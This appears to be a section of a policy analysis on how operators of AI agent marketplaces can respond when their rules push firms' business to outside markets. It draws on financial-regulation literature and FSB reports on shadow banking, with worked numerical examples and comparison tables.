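An operator that finds a harmful leak can try to reduce it or accept it. Financial authorities have tried or proposed most of the options, which act on different parts of the condition for leaving, c − b > d + m. The earlier example of a strict rule and a good substitute helps compare them. The rule cost the firm $4 per $100 of work and brought it $1 of benefits, so leaving saved it a net $3. Leaving cost $1.50, so the firm came out $1.50 ahead. A response has to remove that gain to keep the firm inside.

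### Extending the perimeter

The operator could try to bring the outside market under the same rules. A firm that moved there would no longer escape the cost, so it would have to find a substitute the rules didn't cover, probably a worse one. In the example, if d rose from 50 cents to $3, leaving would cost $4 in total and the firm would stay.

Britain extended its perimeter with the 1979 Banking Act, which Brunnermeier and colleagues describe as the logical next step after the fringe bank rescue. The fringe banks had borrowed in the wholesale market, mostly from institutions rather than small savers, yet the Bank of England still felt it had to step in. If the authorities are going to rescue a group of firms, they have good reason to supervise them first. But the Act came more than five years after the property crash, and business could still leave the banks altogether, as it did in 1979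 when companies got around the corset by selling bills to investors.

The operator of an agent market can't pass a law, but it could buy a rival market, persuade the rival to adopt its rules, or ask a government to require agents to use approved markets. Even a government would have trouble applying that requirement to firms that run their own agents on open models. Hadfield and Koh note that users can modify such models as they like.

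Extending the rules to the two or three largest outside markets may be enough for specialised work, where the remaining alternatives are poor. It would do little for purchases of data or computing power, because the closest substitute is buying directly from the seller. It could also create new obligations, because customers of a market the operator has approved may expect the operator to help them if that market fails.

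### Drawing the line by function or size

Rules can also apply to any firm that does a particular job, or does a lot of it, whatever type of firm it is. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that supervisors list the key financial markets in their country and identify the institutions whose failure would seriously disrupt one of them. Each institution could then reduce its business in that market or accept regulation. Supervisors would publish their criteria, and institutions could appeal.

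An exemption reduces c to zero for the firms that get it, so the rules give them no reason to leave. Larger firms can shrink to qualify, so activity tends to cluster just below the threshold. Brunnermeier and colleagues would welcome such shrinking among hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds for large investors) because they want the funds to be small enough to fail safely. They didn't expect the approach to change much in 2009, because the Federal Reserve already supervised the few large American investment houses that remained.

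In an agent market, whether clustering below a threshold is good depends on where the harm comes from. Suppose the operator exempts firms with fewer than 1,000 jobs a month from its checks, and a firm with 1,100 jobs cuts back to 999. If the operator was worried that the failure of a large firm would disrupt the market, the rule has worked. If it was worried that any unchecked job might harm a customer, the rule has prevented 101 jobs but left the other 999 unchecked. In either case, the operator should count all the work done for the same verified owner together, or firms will split their jobs among several accounts.

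Small firms can also fail together, as Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge. Agents could make this danger worse, because thousands of small firms might use the same model and make the same mistake on the same day. An operator with a size threshold would also need to know how much of its market depends on each model.

They also suggest putting the boundary where few customers will switch across it. They would leave most hedge funds unregulated but require high minimum investments or restrict withdrawals, so that ordinary savers don't treat the funds as an alternative to a bank. Similarly, an operator could require bonds for specialised work, which is hard to get done elsewhere, but not for data purchases. The operator could then end up regulating the work that can't be done elsewhere rather than the work that does the most harm.

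### Cutting links with the outside

An operator could also make the outside market less useful, which raises d. It might forbid its members to sell there, or stop outside markets from using its records of agents' past behavior. In the example, such measures would have to make leaving at least $1.50 more expensive.

Brunnermeier and colleagues doubted that a financial regulator could do this for long. Of their four objections to legal prohibitions, evasion is probably the most serious for agent markets, because a member could keep one agent inside the sandbox to buy whatever its outside agents needed. The objection that prohibitions are illiberal is weaker when a private operator imposes them, since firms join by choice. Competition authorities might still object if a dominant market barred its members from dealing with rivals.

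A milder approach would be to withhold legal protection from business outside the boundary. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that borrowers could avoid limits on how much they can borrow against a home by taking out a second mortgage or borrowing from abroad. To discourage this, they suggest that courts enforce a home loan only if it is a first mortgage from a bank based in the country, which would include foreign banks' subsidiaries but not their branches. Lenders could still make other loans, but few would want to because they would have no legal way to recover the money.

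A legislature could do something similar by making an agent's contracts enforceable only if the agent had a registered owner. This would raise d a lot for a $10,000 job, because a firm that hired an unregistered agent would have no one to sue. It would hardly change d for a 32-cent data purchase, because almost nobody would go to court over 32 cents.

### Rules that apply only when needed

A rule that applies only some of the time, or only to some transactions, has a lower average cost, so firms have less reason to avoid it. Brunnermeier and colleagues want financial rules to constrain firms mainly during booms. They admit that this takes courage, because everything looks fine in a boom, and a rule that prevents a crash may seem unnecessary in retrospect. They therefore want regulators to announce in advance what will trigger tighter rules, such as house prices rising faster than a stated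 rate. They also prefer a series of gradual steps to a single trigger, and cite a 1991 American banking law as an example of the right procedure.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, has taken a similar approach to AI agents in non-binding guidance. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), the FSB advises firms to set clear, risk-based thresholds for when an agent must ask a person for approval.

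In the previous section's example, the operator required approval for every purchase, at a cost of $3 each, and 37.5 percent of firms left. If it required approval only for the riskiest tenth of purchases, the average cost would fall to 30 cents a purchase, less than the $1 of inside benefits, so no firm would gain by leaving completely.

But a firm might move only its risky purchases, where the rule still costs $2 more per purchase than its benefits are worth. For most firms this isn't worthwhile, because the $12,000 cost of connecting to an outside market, spread over 2,400 risky purchases in two years, comes to $5 each. A firm that already has an outside account doesn't pay this, and it will move its risky purchases if it loses less than $2 on each by using the substitute. Half of such firms would do so. The operator would lose few purchases, but they would be the most dangerous ones.

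Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest announcing the triggers in advance, but Tomašev and colleagues advise keeping them secret. An operator could publish triggers that depend on the whole market, such as a sudden rise in trading, and keep secret the ones it uses to judge a particular agent's conduct.

### Reciprocal rules

Booms happen at different times in different countries, so Brunnermeier and colleagues would give more power to the country where the lending takes place. But that country may have no control over the capital of a foreign bank's branch, as happened in the British leak. Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the financial crisis, is meant to solve this for the counter-cyclical buffer, extra capital that banks must hold in a boom. When one country raises its buffer, other countries are expected to apply the increase to their own banks' lending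 there. A bank then can't escape the cost (c in the formula) by making the same loan through a foreign branch.

International agreements can be slow to take effect. Portfolio also reports on an independent review, led by former FSB chair Randal Quarles, that followed a 2025 finding that countries were implementing the FSB's recommendations late or not at all. The review mainly blamed differences in national law, market structure and political capacity, but also criticised the FSB's own procedures.

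Agent markets would also have to overcome the collective action problem that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Suppose two similar markets both require approval for every purchase. If one drops the rule, it might attract 375 firms from the other, as the outside market did in the earlier example. At $500 a month per firm, it would gain $187,500 a month in fees, while most of the harm would fall on other people. Each operator therefore has a reason to drop the rule and to suspect that the other will drop it too.

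An agreement is more likely to last if there are few operators, if each can check what the others are doing, and if breaking it has serious consequences. For example, the other markets could refuse to deal with agents from a market that had dropped the rule. Common technical protocols could also help by blocking agents without a verified owner. But a market that never joined the agreement would benefit from it, because more firms would be looking for somewhere without the rule.

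### Raising the benefits of being inside

The operator could leave the rule alone and give members more in return, for example by settling disputes faster or offering better insurance. The firm in the example needs at least another $1.50 of benefits per $100 of work. Members are unlikely to resist this. In the approval example, doubling the inside benefits cut exit by two-thirds.

Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend keeping the costs and benefits of regulation roughly in line, and give deposit insurance as an example of a benefit. They say its main risk is that savers with fully insured deposits don't need to care how a bank is run, so even a very bad bank can attract more money by paying slightly more interest. An insurance premium that matched each bank's riskiness would solve this. Such a premium is difficult to set, although they think Canada's deposit insurer has had some success.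 They therefore want a minimum level of capital below which supervisors would quickly step in.

A liability pool for agents could have the same problem. Suppose the operator charges every member a premium of 50 cents per $100 of work. If a careful firm causes an average of 20 cents in claims for that much work and a careless one causes $2, the careful firm overpays by 30 cents and the careless one underpays by $1.50. More careless firms will join, the operator will have to raise the premium, and careful firms will start to leave. To prevent this, the operator would have to base premiums on each firm's record and expel the worst firms.

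The operator should also favour benefits that depend on doing the work inside the sandbox, such as dispute settlement, over a membership badge that is just as useful outside it.

### Accepting the leak and monitoring it

If the operator accepts the leak, nothing in the formula changes and the firm in the example leaves. The operator can still watch where the business goes, as financial authorities do with lending and investment outside banks.

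The FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) covers 29 jurisdictions that produce more than 90 percent of the world's output. Non-bank financial firms held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51 percent of global financial assets. Their assets grew by 9.4 percent that year, compared with 4.7 percent for banks.

This growth doesn't measure a leak from banking, because the total includes pension funds and insurers, which have their own rules, and some of the growth came from rising prices. Higher share prices accounted for more than 85 percent of the growth in equity funds, while new money from investors accounted for more than 85 percent of the growth in bond funds. Similarly, an operator that saw outside trade grow would need to know whether purchases had increased or only prices had.

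After collecting these totals, the FSB picks out the firms that might pose the same dangers as banks, based on what they do, not their legal form. This narrower group held $76.3 trillion, 12.7 percent more than a year earlier. About three-quarters of it was in funds whose investors might all try to withdraw at once. The FSB deliberately errs on the side of including too much and ignores any safeguards the firms already have.

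It still has trouble measuring private credit, broadly the loans that funds and other non-banks make directly to companies. Statistical and regulatory reports have no standard definition of it, so national authorities had to rely on indirect measures and market intelligence. Operators will probably have the same difficulty with firms that run their own agents outside any marketplace.

Monitoring also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The European Central Bank, in its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026), calls for policy on non-banks to take more account of the stability of the whole financial system, which goes beyond monitoring. According to Brunnermeier and colleagues, many supervisors seem not to have fully understood before the 2007 crisis how much banks relied on their conduits.

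An operator could follow the FSB's two steps by listing every outside market it can find, then studying the ones whose failure would hurt the people its rule is meant to protect. It could also require members to report their outside guarantees and prepaid balances, since losses on these could come back into the sandbox.

### How tight a rule should be if some activity will leave

Two economic models support very different responses to a leak. *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation* (Plantin, 2014) shows how a tighter capital requirement can increase the total risk in the financial system. In Plantin's model, people use their claims on banks as money. If a bank's loans go bad, its customers have less to spend, and the businesses that serve them have to change their plans at some cost. The bank ignores this cost, so without a capital requirement it would fund too much of its lending with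 these claims.

Banks can get around the requirement by secretly selling claims on their loans to money market funds. But a fund can't tell whether a bank is selling because it needs cash or because it knows the loans are bad, so it offers a lower price.

Suppose 90 percent of banks have good loans, and half of all banks have a profitable use for cash. Banks with good loans and no profitable use for cash refuse to sell at the lower price. The remaining sellers are the 10 percent of banks with bad loans and the 45 percent with good loans and a use for cash. A claim that pays $1 if the loans are good is therefore worth 45/55 of a dollar, or about 82 cents. In the regulated market, where all the banks sell, it is worth 90 cents.

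If a tighter rule stops a bank from selling $10 of these claims openly, the bank loses the $9 in cash that the sale would have raised. To raise the same $9 secretly, it has to sell $11 of claims, so the rule has replaced $10 of visible risk with $11 of hidden risk.

Plantin concludes that it may be best to relax the rule until banks no longer want to sell secretly. The alternative is to make the rule very strict. A bank that has already sold all its claims can't respond to further tightening, while banks that stay out of the secret market become safer. A strict rule works better if few banks are likely to use the secret market. A rule between these extremes may be worse than either.

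Bengui and Bianchi (2019), in *Macroprudential Policy with Leakages*, are more optimistic. They model a country where people can borrow only up to a fraction of their income. In a crisis, people spend less and local prices fall, which lowers the value of their income. They can then borrow less and have to cut spending further. Borrowers ignore their own contribution to this spiral, and a tax on borrowing in good times makes the spiral less severe.

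Some borrowers don't have to pay the tax on borrowing. The tax makes crises milder, so these borrowers feel safer and borrow more. In the model, this offsets only part of the benefit of a small tax, so introducing one still leaves everyone better off, including the people who pay it. The leak could make the best tax lower, because the tax prevents less borrowing, or higher, because the untaxed borrowers' extra debt makes it more important to prevent a crisis.

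In a model with figures based largely on Argentina, a crisis occurs in about 5.5 percent of years without the tax and 0.5 percent if everyone pays it. Crises are only slightly more frequent when half of all borrowers escape the tax than when everyone pays. Those who escape it gain the most, since they get a safer economy without paying the tax.

The two models reach different conclusions mainly because they describe different kinds of leak. In Plantin's model, the bank that faces the rule moves its own risk outside the rule's reach and takes more risk for each dollar it raises there. In Bengui and Bianchi's, the people who pay the tax borrow less, while other people borrow somewhat more.

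Bengui and Bianchi's main results also take the number of untaxed borrowers as fixed. They sketch a version in which people can pay to escape the tax, but people decide whether to do so before the government sets the tax. A government that committed to a tax in advance would have to consider how many people it would drive out, and Bengui and Bianchi leave that case for future research. An operator can therefore take little reassurance from their model about exit, which is Goodhart's main concern.

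Plantin's result also depends on his assumptions. It is less likely to hold if each extra secret sale costs the bank more than the last, because tightening could then reduce total risk. A third model, by Begenau and Landvoigt, falls between the other two. According to a summary by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022), tighter capital rules in this model enlarge shadow banking and make it slightly riskier, but make regulated banks so much safer that the whole system becomes more stable.

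Plantin's model better fits a large firm with an outside account, because the firm can send the same purchase to another market, and its thousandth outside purchase probably costs no more to arrange than its first. Bengui and Bianchi's model fits firms that will stay and comply because they depend on their track records. It also suggests that firms that were never in the sandbox might take more risks if the sandbox made a general crash less likely.

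The approval example shows how these forces affect the choice of a rule. Suppose the operator can choose between a light check that costs $1.50, the original $3 check and a thorough check that costs $4.50. As before, members get $1 of inside benefits, and an unchecked purchase inside does $8 of damage. A stricter check reduces both the damage each purchase does and the number of purchases the remaining firms make. The last three columns give the total monthly damage for different amounts of damage per purchase in the outside market.

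| Check | Damage per purchase inside | Firms that leave | Total if $4 outside | Total if $8 outside | Total if $20 outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 | 0% | $8.0 million | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| $1.50 | $4 | 0% | $3.9 million | $3.9 million | $3.9 million |
| $3.00 | $2 | 37.5% | $2.6 million | $4.1 million | $8.6 million |
| $4.50 | $1 | 75% | $3.2 million | $6.2 million | $15.2 million |

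The $3 check is best if the outside market is fairly safe, perhaps because it has some checks of its own. Otherwise the light check is best, even though it prevents much less damage on each purchase. An operator that knows little about the outside market therefore has good reason to start with the strictest rule that drives nobody out, and to tighten it only after learning what happens to the business that leaves. But even the light check would send about one in eight new firms to the outside market, because new firms have no moving costs.

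The thorough check is never the best choice here, but it could be if most firms could not leave. The table also leaves out the cost of the checks and the value of the purchases that firms stop making, both of which favour a lighter rule.

### Signs that a response is failing

| Response | What it changes in the formula | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the perimeter | Raises d, because the closest substitute no longer avoids the rule | A new kind of market grows just outside the new boundary |
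| Draw the line by function or size | Cuts c to zero for exempt firms | Firms gather just below the limit and the harm continues |
| Cut links | Raises d | A few members buy far more than they could use themselves |
| Apply the rule only when needed | Lowers c on average | Risky work disappears whenever the rule applies, and returns afterwards |
| Agree reciprocal rules | Leaving no longer saves c | One partner's market grows quickly and rejects almost nothing |
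| Raise the benefits inside | Raises b | Insurance claims grow faster than members' work |
| Accept and monitor | Nothing | Outside failures cause losses that the operator didn't expect |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. A member that suddenly buys much more data may have found a new customer, and a partner's market may reject few purchases because its agents are good. The operator would have to inspect some of the transactions before deciding that its response had failed.

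Because members can operate on both sides of the boundary, the operator should track each member's affected work and compare it with the member's other work. If a firm's high-stakes jobs fall by half while its routine jobs keep growing, the firm has probably either moved the high-stakes jobs to another market or stopped using agents for them. Asking the firm may be the quickest way to find out which.

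A rule that keeps getting longer is another bad sign. If an operator has amended its bond rule four times in a year and firms are still splitting up their jobs, a fifth amendment is unlikely to help. Lowering the bond or offering more in return might work better.

An operator may be reluctant to admit that its own rule is failing, so it should decide in advance how it will respond to a leak. Brunnermeier and colleagues similarly want regulators to announce their triggers. For example, the operator could commit to running test jobs in the largest outside market if affected work falls by 5 percent more than similar unaffected work, and to relaxing the rule if the difference reaches 15 percent and the tests show that the outside market is more dangerous. It would also need up-to-date figures, because a firm with an outside account could move its agents in an afternoon. The FSB, by comparison,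 published its totals for the end of 2024 almost a year later.
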